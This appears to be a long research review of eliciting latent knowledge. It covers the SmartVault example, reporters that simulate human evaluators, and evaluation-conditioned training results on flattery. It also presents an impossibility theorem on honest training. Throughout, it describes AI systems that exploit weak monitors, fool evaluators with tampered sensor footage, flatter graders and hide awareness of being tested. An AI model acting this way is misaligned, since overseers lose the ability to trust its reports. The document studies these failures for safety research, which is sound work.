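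One of Lindsey's reasons is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so developers learn less from reading what a model writes. Tools that turn internal activity into text have proved more practical than a complete explanation, and Anthropic has begun building working monitors on them. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

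These tools can already reveal some latent knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the text-generating method from the previous section to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. They corroborated such findings with other methods. In a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with this tool than without it.

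Labels made with such a tool could correct a reporter wherever the tool exposes a theft. But to approve a plan, the owner has to know that the tool would have exposed any theft. Explanations that omit part of the predictor's state and contain some false details cannot provide that assurance.

### Settling for human predictions

Developers who can accept weaker capabilities can still use the safer option from the previous section, a main model that predicts human predictions. Christiano calls this the obvious strategy in that case.

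The transistor attack shows why this is safer. With the probabilities from the earlier numerical example, humans would expect the camera to show an empty pedestal about 98% of the time, so a planner that relied on their forecasts would reject the plan. The attack looks attractive only when the predictor accounts for memory corruption, because it then forecasts a reassuring picture about half the time. A planner using human forecasts could still choose a theft that humans don't understand, but only by accident or because the model had imitated their forecasts badly.

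This hurts the owner whenever a good defense depends on the same kind of knowledge. If some sequence of memory operations would lock the doors in time, but no human could foresee that, the planner would reject that plan too.

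## A reporter asked to answer as an ideal evaluator would

Labelers differ in how much they notice, and trainers often know which labelers are better. The trainers could record this with every answer, noting for example that one person had ten minutes and knew nothing about memory chips, while another had a week and an AI assistant. A reporter trained on these records could learn how answers change as the evaluator improves. The vault's owner could then ask it how an evaluator better than any in the training data would answer, hoping that a good enough evaluator would give the true answer.

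### An IQ of 1400

In the discussion of the 2022 contest, simeon_c proposed a version of this, reasoning that a reporter that can predict human mistakes must have some model of why people make them. People vary in what they know and in how well they process it, and on many questions only a small minority are right. The trainers would therefore tell the reporter how much information each person had and how capable that person was. It might then learn that people misjudge the diamond only because they lack information or ability. The description could include how many images a person can take in per second, an IQ score, and the benchmark results of any AI assistant. In deployment, the trainers would enter the AI's own capabilities instead of a person's.

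Since no human comes close to those capabilities, simeon_c suggested two ways to collect examples from beyond the human range. People can check some solutions they could never have found, so they can label the work of a narrow algorithm that outperforms them at mathematics. They can also give an algorithm the footage from one camera and keep better cameras for themselves, which lets them check conclusions that no human could have drawn from that footage. But simeon_c acknowledged that the checkers then always know more than the algorithm, so no example combines the most ability with the most information.

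The reply resembled the counterexample about educated labelers. The reporter might reason with the best model of the world that people could extract with all these tricks, while the predictor has knowledge that this model lacks. By assumption, none of the tricks can produce a training example that depends on the missing knowledge, so no label could reveal whether the reporter was translating or reasoning with the best extractable model.

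By then, simeon_c had a similar worry. A reporter told to answer as someone with an IQ of 1400 might conclude that it should use most of what it knows, but the owner needs it to use everything it knows. At such extremes, nobody could tell whether the reporter had understood the request or was still fitting its training data.

An IQ of 1400 also has no settled meaning. IQ scores rank people against one another, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On a normal curve, a score of 195 corresponds to about one person in eight billion, and 1400 is nearly 87 standard deviations above the average. The reporter would have to invent an interpretation, and the training data would not determine which one.

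Another participant wanted to start with evaluators far weaker than any human and improve them in steps, punishing the reporter severely each time a better evaluator caught it exploiting a weaker one. If humans were level 100, a reporter trained only up to level 10 could hardly have learned to simulate them, and might learn never to deceive anyone. The reply was a thought experiment in which someone draws reporters at random from a giant barrel and keeps the first with a perfect training score. That reporter might happen to simulate a level 100 evaluator, even though it never encountered one in training. Real training is not a random draw, but the rules of the builder-breaker game require the builder to show why training would avoid this reporter.

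### Numbered evaluators

Several contest entries shared a structure that the Alignment Research Center summarized with a sequence of evaluators, H(1), H(2), H(3) and so on, whose judgments eventually become correct. Trainers have labels from the first N evaluators and hope that the reporter generalizes to the truth. But the reporter could instead learn to answer as H(M) would, for some finite M greater than N. If simulating H(M) is simpler and faster than translating, nothing in the training favors the translator. H(M) may still overlook some kinds of tampering.

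Attaching the number n to each label rules out a reporter that always answers as H(M). When n is low, the trainers now want the reporter to copy the mistakes of weak evaluators, and a reporter that always answered as H(M) would get those cases wrong. But the easiest way to do well at every n is probably to model how the trainers produced the data and predict the kind of label that usually accompanies each n. If that process could never produce a given number, the most likely explanation for the number may be an accident.

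Much depends on this in the example of the 1,000 invented thefts. Suppose a level 1 evaluator notices only group A, level 2 notices A and B, and level 3 notices A, B and C. The owner asks the reporter to answer as a level 4 evaluator would.

| What the reporter takes "level 4" to mean | Thefts it misses |
|---|---|
| An evaluator who knows everything the predictor has captured | 0 |
| An evaluator with the best model that humans could reach | 100 |
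| A typing error for level 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely | 333 on average |

The last reading is worse than asking for level 3, which misses only 100, but it can also be the most reasonable one. If one label in 10,000 has a 4 typed by mistake, and the reporter assigns a one-in-a-billion chance that a real level 4 evaluator gave any particular label, then a typing error is 100,000 times as likely as a real level 4 evaluator.

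The same difficulty arises with imaginary sensors. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a model that predicts a sensor's reading from its description. The trainers can collect readings only from sensors they have built, but afterwards they describe one that does not exist, hoping to learn what it would have shown. A model that understands the world well may infer that nobody built the sensor and conclude only that something odd has happened to the dataset. Forcing the model to believe the sensor exists could be no better, because accepting something despite strong evidence against it may lead to very strange predictions. Likewise, a reporter that believed an evaluator with an IQ of 1400 existed would be describing a world that contains such a being, and the being's answers might not be honest.

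### Evaluation-conditioned training

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Alec Harris and colleagues tested the idea on language models by describing the evaluator in each training prompt. They argue that trainers can describe how they give feedback more accurately than they can give the right feedback. In inoculation prompting, the closest existing technique, trainers explicitly request a bad behavior during training so that the model does not adopt it when nobody asks for it. This requires them to know the bad behavior in advance, whereas a description of the evaluator might cover faults they had not thought of.

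In the first test, on political writing, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,300 prompts with responses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written from a strongly or moderately progressive or conservative standpoint. The prompts came in pairs that took opposite sides of a topic. Responses written from a progressive standpoint were strong for the progressive prompt and weak for the conservative one, and those written from a conservative standpoint were the reverse. Each prompt carried a label describing the standpoint. At test time, the label described an evaluator who had never appeared in training, was "unbiased" and wanted equal rigor for all sides. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged 1,350 new pairs of responses for even-handedness.

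For comparison, the researchers trained one model without labels and another with shuffled labels. The shuffled prompts had the same format, but the labels were unrelated to the responses. If merely mentioning an evaluator made the model fairer, the shuffled model should have improved too.

| Measure | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics: even-handed pairs | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
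| Politics: refusals | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| Arithmetic: wrongful agreement | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Arithmetic: accuracy | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

The model trained with shuffled labels did no better than the one trained without labels, so the improvement came from the match between labels and responses. But the untuned model, which had never seen the slanted responses, was the most even-handed, so training with correct labels avoided a little under half of the damage from those responses. The judge also belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the training responses, and Harris and colleagues treat the results as showing the direction of the effect rather than its exact size.

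A reader of the team's earlier forum post, *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, objected that the political test might only recover an ability that the fine-tuning had destroyed. The team agreed. They were imagining a developer who needs to train a writing model but has only slanted articles, and they exaggerated the slant so that a small experiment could show an effect. This is a fair way to test whether labels limit the harm of bad data, but it does not show that labels can draw out knowledge the model was not already expressing.

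The same reader asked whether the model was extrapolating at all. If the four standpoints are −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a line from left to right, an unbiased evaluator is at 0, in the middle of the trained range. The team replied that they were interpolating between left and right but extrapolating from more bias to less, and both descriptions fit. Reaching the SmartVault's ideal evaluator is harder because it takes extrapolation alone, since that evaluator knows more than everyone in the training set and isn't between any two of them.

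### Flattery and one-digit sums

In the arithmetic test, a user presents an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model has to label it correct or incorrect. The evaluator's "suggestibility" s determines how much it rewards the model for agreeing with a wrong answer.

| User's answer | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Incorrect | 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | s |
| Right | Correct | 1 or s, whichever is larger |
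| Right | Incorrect | 0 |

Harris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with s drawn evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. The label gave s as a percentage of its maximum, so training covered labels from 33% to 100%. At test time the label was 0%, which describes an evaluator who does not reward flattery.

Wrongful agreement fell from 47.9% in the untuned model to 21.6% in the model trained with correct labels. These figures appear to be shares of all verdicts, because the untuned model's wrongful agreements and correct verdicts add up to exactly 100%. About half of the users' answers were wrong, so the untuned model accepted roughly 95% of the wrong answers, and the trained model still accepted more than 40% of them. The trained model's figure is an average over nine runs. In six of them the model learned to follow the label closely, and in the other three it still tended to agree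 with the user.

Training gave the two comparison models little incentive to improve. The average value of s in training is 1, so a model that cannot infer s earns an average of 1 for accepting a wrong answer and exactly 1 for rejecting it. The same is true of a model with shuffled labels. A model with correct labels can earn 1.125 on average by rejecting wrong answers when s is below 1 and accepting them when s is above 1. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to use the correct labels and could apply what it learned to labels outside the trained range. The experiment does not show that labels work better than discarding the evaluators who reward flattery and training on the rest. The team had suggested in the forum post that a task with only two possible answers may not show the method's advantage over training on the strictest evaluators.

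Harris and colleagues also used information that the vault's owner would not have to decide when to stop training. Every 50 steps, they checked the model at s = 0.25, a value they had held out of training, and used the results to help choose among saved versions of the model. An equivalent check for the SmartVault would require correct answers from a better evaluator than any available, and an owner who had those answers could train on them directly. According to the forum post, the arithmetic result also depended heavily on details such as printing the label in bold, expressing s as a percentage and rewarding the model for varied answers early on.

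The results do count against the most pessimistic view, that a model would disregard an unfamiliar label. The political model responded to the label "unbiased", although no evaluator with that label had ever graded it, and most of the arithmetic runs became stricter than at any label in training. Harris and colleagues had considered the objection that a model might "roll to disbelieve", meaning that it would not believe such a demanding evaluator exists. They expect a model to believe the label at least partly, because the label is often its best information about how it will be graded, but they say they are uncertain. In their first arithmetic experiment, flattery rose slightly again when the label was close to 0%, perhaps because the label was too far from anything in training. Results from models with seven or eight billion parameters are also weak evidence about a predictor that understands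 the world well enough to know which evaluators could exist.

Teaching a model to recognize weak evaluators may also be risky. The arithmetic model was rewarded for flattering more when the label described a more suggestible evaluator, and it learned to do so. A reader of the forum post warned that the method could make a model better at exploiting weak monitors. An owner who used the method would have to make sure that the reporter never inferred from another clue that its real audience was easy to fool.

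### When every evaluator is wrong

The evaluators' faults in both tests were biases. None of the political evaluators lacked a fact. The arithmetic evaluators knew when an answer was wrong but sometimes rewarded it anyway, and the model could already do the arithmetic. Training also always included some evaluator who favored the right behavior. Half the arithmetic evaluators rewarded the correct verdict more than flattery. Every political prompt had a standpoint from which the training response was strong, so a model could become even-handed by combining the better half of each side's responses. In group D, by contrast, every trained evaluator looks at a theft and says that the diamond is safe.

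Better information about who is reliable wouldn't change this. *REALM* (2026) describes how to fine-tune a language model on several annotators' answers while estimating an expertise score for each annotator, without any answers known to be correct. The estimated scores ranked the annotators in the correct order in all 15 combinations of dataset and annotator pool. On four datasets with more than two possible answers, annotators whose true expertise was 0.9 received scores between 0.81 and 0.99. But on PIQA, where each question has two options, as "Is the diamond still in the room?" also does, even the reliable annotator scored only 0.28. More importantly, each annotator's score is the same for every case, so somebody who is right 90% of the time gets as much trust on a theft that nobody can see as on an obvious one.

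A more informative test would hold out cases that fool every evaluator used in training. The team behind evaluation-conditioned training plans experiments on computer code in which models of different sizes, or with different amounts of time to think, act as the evaluators. Such an experiment could be adapted as follows:

1. Choose six types of bug and five evaluators, so that each evaluator catches one more type than the one before and type 6 fools them all.
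2. Confirm that the model under test has worked out the effects of type 6 bugs, for example because it correctly predicts the faulty output of programs that contain them.
3. Train the model on the evaluators' verdicts, labeled 1 to 5, using working programs and programs with the first five types of bug.
4. Fix every setting, including when to stop, by looking only at levels 1 to 5.
5. Ask for the verdict of a level 6 or ideal evaluator on 200 programs with type 6 bugs and 200 similar programs that work.

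The working programs matter because better evaluators reject more code. A model might learn only to become stricter as the evaluator's level rises, and it would then reject all 400 programs. A simulator of the level 5 evaluator would approve all 400. A truthful reporter would do well on both the working and the broken programs, but the other two would each be right about exactly half of the 400, so the researchers would have to report the two groups separately to tell those models apart.

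A harder version would put programs with type 6 bugs into the training set, with approvals from all five evaluators. This is closer to the vault, where trainers would unknowingly include such cases. The training data would then directly show that better evaluators approve these programs just as weaker ones do. To answer correctly, the reporter would have to infer from the word "ideal" that an ideal evaluator would reject them.

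Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, since the researchers can grade type 6 bugs only because they understand them. That makes the researchers level 6 evaluators, and the model might have learned to simulate them. The team accepts a similar limit in the forum post, noting that every proof of concept has to pretend that some available data is out of reach. But a failure would be informative, because if labels could not draw out knowledge that the model demonstrably had and the researchers could check, there would be little reason to rely on labels for a fact about transistors that nobody knew.

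### Small steps between predictors

Some prize-winning contest entries also used a gradual sequence, but varied the predictor rather than the evaluator. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each. Training would favor small changes from one reporter to the next, rather than a simple final reporter. The first predictor might be so simple that translating it is the easiest way to answer questions. After that, updating the translator might always require a smaller change than replacing it with a human simulator.

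Suppose a human simulator takes 1,000 bits to describe and a translator for the final predictor takes 5,000. Training the final reporter from scratch would favor the simulator. If the trainers instead go through 100 predictors and each update to the translator takes 50 bits, switching to the simulator takes 20 times as many bits as the update at every step. The reporter stays truthful throughout, even though the updates add up to the same 5,000 bits. The Alignment Research Center connects this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because staying honest needs only small changes.

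Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on and off by fixed rules, a predictor can follow every cell. It can also follow gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid, and there may be nothing halfway between the two methods. The predictor can still change smoothly, by averaging the two forecasts and giving the new method a tiny weight at first, but the translator needs a complete translation of the new method as soon as it covers that method at all. If this translation takes 3,000 bits and a human simulator takes 1,000, training will favor adding the human simulator.

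The resulting reporter would translate whatever the predictor worked out by its old method and guess what a human would say about the rest. At the SmartVault, it might keep reporting thefts by robbers truthfully for years, but begin to answer "Yes" about thefts that the predictor understood only through its newer method.

A defender can reply that a predictor with two methods would often need to convert between them. For example, it might track gliders across most of the grid but track individual cells where two gliders collide. A reporter could use that conversion. The Alignment Research Center answers that, in the cases it worries about, improving the new method would help the predictor more than learning to convert, until the new method replaced the old one. This adds another pessimistic assumption to several others, but it is enough to defeat the proposal under the contest's rules.

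## Why all five fail when the observations mislead

Each of the five simulators works out what somebody would conclude from the observations. Let o stand for those observations (the earlier video, the action log and the predicted video), M for the simulated human's model of the world, z for the predictor's internal state and q for the question. The reporters then give these answers:

- Simulator: P_M(answer to q | o)
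- Translator: the answer to q in the situation that z describes

The five simulators differ in their models M and in how skillfully they calculate, but z affects their answers only through the predicted video in o. Suppose two states, z₁ and z₂, produce the same o, but the diamond is in the vault in z₁ and gone in z₂. A simulator, unlike the translator, has to give the same answer for both states, so it is wrong about one of them. A better M may change that answer, but it changes it for both states, so the simulator is still wrong about one.

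Christiano and colleagues write out both reporters as short programs for the Game of Life. The predictor follows every cell of the grid, but humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. Humans explain these counts with a few kinds of object. One kind, A, stays still and has a size of 4. Suppose an A is really a two-by-two square of live cells. Four live cells above, below, left and right of an empty one also never change and give a count of 4. The translator searches the predictor's grid for the square, so it can tell the two patterns apart. The simulator reduces the grid to counts and then infers which objects a human would suppose were there, so it reports an A with the same probability for both patterns.

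Two states of the SmartVault's predictor can share all their observations because, in the detailed version of the setup, the predictor samples one possible situation at a time, and z describes the sample. This holds even though the labelers see the same earlier video and action log that the predictor starts from. In the transistor example, once the diamond appears on screen, the predictor assigns tampering 49 times the probability of a successful defense, so about 49 of every 50 samples with that same video contain a theft. A human who had learned about memory corruption would put the chance that the diamond is safe at 2% for every one of them, which is the average of the translator's answers. Even with a perfectly good model, this human could not tell which sample is the exception. If the samples split evenly instead, any reporter that depended on o alone would get half of them wrong.

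An owner who only has to approve or reject the plan would be content with the 2%. The greater danger in the SmartVault comes from observations that differ in a way M ignores. Somebody who has never heard of memory corruption couldn't tell the log of a transistor attack from the log of a plan that involves no tampering.

### Lacking information, concepts or time

Friedl and colleagues describe several ways in which an AI can know more than the person questioning it. The person may lack information. Astronomers had inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, for example, but nobody had knowingly observed it until Johann Galle did in 1846. The person may also lack concepts. For example, a drone operator may receive all of the drone's laser measurements but be unable to make out any shapes in them. Or the person may lack the time to reason as far as a machine with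 more computing power, even when both have the same information and the same model.

The five simulated humans lack different things:

| Simulated human | Information | Concepts | Time to reason | Thefts missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeler who skips the ventilation log | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking | 640 |
| A human who thinks for longer | Lacking | Lacking | Supplied | 300 |
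| A human who has learned more science | Lacking | Supplied as far as the research budget allows | Supplied | 100 |
| A human helped by AI | Lacking, unless the judge can read the predictor's state | Supplied as far as the budget allows | Supplied | 100 at best |
| An ideal evaluator | Depends on what "ideal" means | Depends on what "ideal" means | Depends on what "ideal" means | 0, 100 or 333 on average |

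All the invented attacks leave traces in the log, so lack of information affects the counts only for the labeler who skips part of it. A real vault could also lose its diamond to something that leaves no trace in o. For example, if the predictor received a signal from a sensor that the labelers could not see, a simulated human who knew all of physics might still have to guess whether the diamond was there.

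Only the ideal evaluator could catch every theft. An evaluator who could see z, understand it and work through all of it would always agree with the translator. But a reporter could predict that evaluator's answers only by translating z itself, so imagining the evaluator saves no work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* aims to elicit a model's latent knowledge of an "ideal" evaluator. But a model could know a lot about such an evaluator without connecting that knowledge to what it has worked out about the diamond.

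Combining simulators does not help much, because the others also miss most of the thefts that a better-informed simulator misses. In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train a variety of reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. With the first four simulators in the table, this rule would still let through the 100 thefts in group D. The Alignment Research Center similarly argues that selecting reporters that agree with one another can help only if some of them are already translators.

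### How search finds the remaining thefts

A reporter that misses 100 thefts may pose little risk if the planner picks at random and most plans are sound. Suppose the SmartVault's planner can choose from the 1,000 thefts and 9,000 sound plans, and every reporter correctly calls the sound ones safe. If the planner picks at random among the plans reported safe, its chance of picking a theft is 600 / 9,600, or 6.3%, with the plain human simulator. The chance falls to 300 / 9,300, or 3.2%, with the patient simulator, and to 100 / 9,100, or 1.1%, with the educated one.

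However, a planner searches through many plans, and a staged video can look better than any genuine one. Suppose every undetected theft produces a better-looking video than every sound plan, and the planner compares k plans drawn at random from those the reporter labels safe. If a fraction f of all the plans labeled safe are thefts, the planner picks a theft with probability of about 1 − (1 − f)^k.

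| Plans compared | 600 thefts missed | 300 thefts missed | 100 thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 48% | 28% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 96% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cutting the misses from 600 to 100 makes the owner almost six times safer from a planner that picks at random. But a planner that searches poses the same risk as before if it compares about six times as many plans. If it compares all of them, even one missed theft leaves the owner at risk.

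Under the harsh assumption that every theft looks better than every sound plan, and with the 1% chance per theft from the earlier sections, the full search picks one of the 100 remaining thefts 63% of the time. If the judges gave the same top mark to every video with a diamond on the pedestal, and the planner broke ties at random, the risk would return to 1.1%. An owner might be wise, then, to grade videos only as pass or fail. But this protection disappears if the planner ranks plans by the reporter's confidence, because a simulator becomes more confident when a staged picture removes the small flaws that would make a human hesitate. Staging does not make a translator more confident, because the predictor's state still shows the theft.

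The pressure toward thefts would remain even without a planner. *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* explains that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to train AI systems directly on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If people knew everything the system knew, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers commonly use to fit language models to people's ratings. When the system knows more, people would use its latent knowledge to judge the consequences of its actions. Without that knowledge, training would have the same effect as the planner, because it would strengthen whatever behavior got the best ratings, including behavior that only looked good.

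### Two agents with perfect scores

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues explains why correct training labels cannot rule these simulators out. It uses causal influence diagrams. Like Bayes nets, these diagrams show variables joined by arrows, but they add special symbols for an agent's decisions and reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees the variable before it decides.

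The first example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. In the diagram, circles stand for measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and arrows run from them to a square for the AI's answer. Another circle, Y, stands for sunshine, which influences the measurements but is not measured itself. The developers see the same measurements as the AI, so they cannot make the reward depend directly on Y, and the diagram has no arrow from Y to the reward.

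The theorem rests on two definitions. An answer is honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable, given what it observes:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations), for every alternative ŷ

Pr_A stands for the agent's own probabilities, so an honest answer can be false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a soccer referee who relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate. When the linesmen are wrong, the referee honestly makes a false call. A paranoid referee who wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules them is also honest.

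An agent is robustly capable if it responds to every change in its environment with a policy that earns the highest expected reward. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", and the AI earns its reward for being right about the actual weather. A robustly capable AI that learns about the fault stops trusting the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

Developers cannot observe an AI's beliefs, so they reward true answers and hope to get honest ones. Friedl and colleagues show that this is reasonable if the observations determine the truth and the agent is capable enough, because its best guess is then always correct and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Problems arise in situations outside training.

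To model the source of the reward, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, E, who gives a best guess about Y based on what E can observe. The AI earns a point when its answer matches that guess. The proof goes as follows:

1. Define two rewards. The truth reward pays one point for the most probable value of Y given what the AI observes, and the approval reward pays one point for matching E.
2. During training, E is always right. An answer that earns one reward also earns the other, so the same policies are optimal for both.
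3. By assumption, E is wrong in at least one situation outside training. There, the answer that earns the truth reward gets nothing under the approval reward, and the reverse.
4. Consider an agent that is robustly capable at earning the approval reward in every situation. By step 2, its behavior in training is also optimal for the truth reward.
5. The training method is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training, so it may produce this one, which answers dishonestly in the situation from step 3.

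For example, an honest reporter and the plain human simulator both score 9,400 out of 9,400 on the vault's 400 obvious thefts and 9,000 sound plans. More feedback of the same kind would raise both scores equally. To separate the two reporters, the developers need a case in which the evaluator's verdict is wrong but the true answer is rewarded. But the evaluator determines the reward, so when the verdict is wrong, the simulator gets the point.

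A companion theorem covers training sets that include cases the evaluator gets wrong. If the AI can learn to predict those mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the AI is 95% sure that a thief has used a vent but expects the labeler to write "safe" with 90% probability. Answering "safe" then earns 0.9 points on average and answering "gone" earns 0.1, so training rewards the simulator. If developers leave these cases out, the simulator still ties with an agent that answers truthfully.

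This argument also applies to the five idealizations. The proof could instead reward matching someone better informed than the real evaluator, such as a scientist with a year to think. Every step still works as long as that person would also be right throughout training and wrong somewhere outside it.

Friedl and colleagues also make generous assumptions about their evaluator. It uses the same variables as the AI, reasons with a correct model of the world and always makes the best use of that model, so it can lack only information. They admit that this is too optimistic. But the proof needs only one way for the evaluator to go wrong, and real evaluators who also lack concepts or time have more.

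Better incentives may not solve the problem. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. This works because the auctioneer actually hands over the object and takes the money. Friedl and colleagues point out that a deployed AI typically gets no reward for an honest answer, so its honesty has to carry over from training to situations where honesty isn't rewarded.

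The paper's abstract says that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behavior can produce an honest agent with certainty. But step 5 of the proof assumes that training does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally over the others. Gradient descent may well favor some of them, even when the feedback concerns only behavior. If developers could show that it favored translators, the theorem would not apply. The theorem also does not cover methods that use more than behavior, and Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that such methods seem necessary.

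### A reporter that reasons for itself

Friedl and colleagues treat the simulator as an agent with the wrong goal, which seeks the evaluator's approval although it could give the true answer. In *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, Simon Skade argues instead that a human simulator goes wrong because it works out answers for itself rather than looking them up in the predictor, whether or not it wants to look good to anyone.

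Skade imagines training an AI without a predictor, using only questions that humans can answer and their correct answers. Skade expects this AI to learn to figure out the answer, since predicting what humans think would add a step without simplifying the reasoning. Predicting people would become more attractive if the answers contained many human errors. If the AI is then asked a question that no human could answer without years of research, it fails whatever its goal, because its training didn't give it the ability to do better.

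This is why the SmartVault has a predictor. It trains on camera data, so it can learn more than humans can label. A reporter that consults the predictor can benefit from this, but one that reasons for itself has the same limits as the AI without a predictor. Skade concludes that the aim is to give the reporter the right structure, which is a different problem from giving it the right objective.

The formula for simulators supports much of this diagnosis. If we replace P_M with any other function of o, human or not, the reporter still gives the same answer whenever o is the same. A reporter could reason with concepts no person has used and still miss a theft that shows up only in z. Skade mentions such reporters and thinks "human simulator" is a bad name because it suggests the reporter is trying to imitate people.

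But a reporter can also read from the predictor what the labelers will believe about the diamond, which may be easier to translate than the diamond's location. Skade acknowledges this as a possible obstacle and sets it aside. A reporter that used this shortcut would depend on the predictor's internal state, as Skade wants, and still give a human simulator's answers. The reporter therefore has to read specifically the variables that track the diamond, rather than those that track opinions about it.

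Skade's view affects how developers might fix the reporter. They might try to change its goal if it were a capable agent with the wrong one. But if the reporter never used the relevant part of z, even trying to be truthful would not help, because it would not be using the information it needed to answer correctly.

### Questions that reflection might settle

Some questions may have no answer beyond what people would conclude after enough thought. Whether the diamond is in the vault does not depend on anyone's opinion, but whether its owner should sell it to pay for a school might depend on what the owner would decide after long, well-informed reflection. If so, a reporter that correctly simulated that reflection would give the right answer by definition.

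Christiano and colleagues use this idea to define a goal for a powerful AI without first having to settle what a good future is. Nobody today can judge the distant future, but people can usually tell whether the next day has gone well for them. The proposal therefore passes the decision along a chain of ever wiser delegates:

1. The AI considers many possible futures and the people in them, most of whom are slightly later versions of its user.
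2. The user asks plain questions about what has happened to these people and chooses the one whose judgment to trust, H₁. If the user would miss a meal tomorrow under one plan and eat properly under another, the person who has eaten is the better choice.
3. The AI predicts whom H₁ would choose in the same way, and that person becomes H₂.
4. This continues for a very long time, and the AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

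A delegate can also choose to trust another person or a machine. The AI does not have to foresee the last delegate's values in detail, because it mainly has to keep people safe and gain resources they can use once they know what they want. Christiano and colleagues say it is not at all clear that the chain leads to a good outcome, but that people face much the same uncertainty without AI, because everyone already relies on tomorrow's self to act sensibly.

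Every link in this chain depends on facts that an observer may be unable to see. The well-fed, cheerful person on camera tomorrow might be a moving picture, an actor, a machine built to look human, or the user with tiny computers controlling some neurons. A human simulator would approve a convincing fake, and the fake or its maker would choose the delegates from then on. If each daily handover had a 0.1% chance of going to an impostor, the chance of at least one within two years would be 52%. An AI that searched for futures its user would like could make an impostor far more likely than random error would.

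A truthful reporter would only have to report that the person does not look normal for the normal reason, not explain how somebody produced the fake. Christiano and colleagues compare two conversations. When somebody asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris", people assume that he remembers it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and makes him say "Paris", it is plainly false that he answered because he learned it in school. But when somebody asks him for a random number and he says "7", people expect no explanation beyond chance, so Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as the reporter's answer even if tiny machines had influenced his choice.

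This tolerance leaves the chain open to subtle manipulation. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement. A person watches it and decides five years later, after what seems like ordinary reflection, to devote their life to making paperclips. Every factual question about those five years has a reassuring answer. The person was safe, ate well and thought things over, so neither the person nor the reporter can point to a day when something went wrong.

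Christiano and colleagues would try to detect this by comparing possible lives. Suppose the person could have watched any of a thousand advertisements and had no strong preference among them beforehand. If 999 of the resulting selves think the paperclip plan is bad and only one loves it, the AI should discount the exception. This comparison doesn't require anyone to understand how the advertisement works, but the AI must say what would have happened in lives that never took place, including lives in which an adversary acted differently. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether that is reasonable to ask.

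The AI might also find that making its user's future selves easy to please is easier than doing anything useful for them. The proposed remedy is to have a person from one possible future judge a different one, so that making the people in a future easier to please does not improve its score. But a reader of *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* raises another problem, which is that the AI might still satisfy values that people really have but would give up if they could elicit the latent knowledge in their own brains. Long reflection might uncover some of that knowledge, but nothing in the chain guarantees it.

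Comparing possible lives can also give the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine that almost any unfamiliar atmosphere would make people lose their minds, too gradually for an outsider to notice. If the AI considered a thousand atmospheres and people stayed sane in only ten of them, the comparison would discount the sane people as exceptions. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also have the AI give more weight to conditions like those people have lived in so far. The AI would then need to know which changes in conditions affect human judgment, including changes whose effects no human has noticed.

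## Whether penalties on the reporter can separate these simulators from a truthful one

A truthful reporter and a simulator can give identical answers throughout training, so Christiano and colleagues also look at how a reporter arrives at its answers. They add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

The penalty measures a property of the reporter other than its answers, such as its size or running time, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels contain no errors, training should select the reporter with the smaller penalty. Friedl and colleagues don't rule this out, since their theorem assumes that training has no such preference.

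### Description length

Penalizing complexity might favor a translator over a simulator, because a simulator has to contain the simulated human's whole model of the world and a way of reasoning with it, while a translator only needs a way to locate each human concept in the predictor. This is more likely to work if the trainers build a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator then needs only a few concepts, but the simulator still needs most of the human model to interpret the video. Even one trustworthy answer could be valuable, because the trainers could require a more general reporter's answers to be consistent with it.

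But a translator grows with the predictor, while the simulator stays the same size because the human model hasn't changed. To report how many people are in a room, a translator can be short if the predictor represents solid bodies, but it may need to be longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer again for atoms or fields. In the Game of Life, a translator has to store the full pattern of cells for every object humans recognize. If the patterns become larger, the translator grows in proportion, while the rules for how the objects behave grow more slowly.

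Giving the simulated human more patience or more scientific knowledge also makes the simulator larger. Suppose the plain simulator takes 10,000 bits to describe. A thorough search procedure adds 500 bits, and 200 scientific principles add 20 bits each, so a simulator with both additions takes 14,500 bits. Suppose also that fitting the labels takes priority over the penalty.

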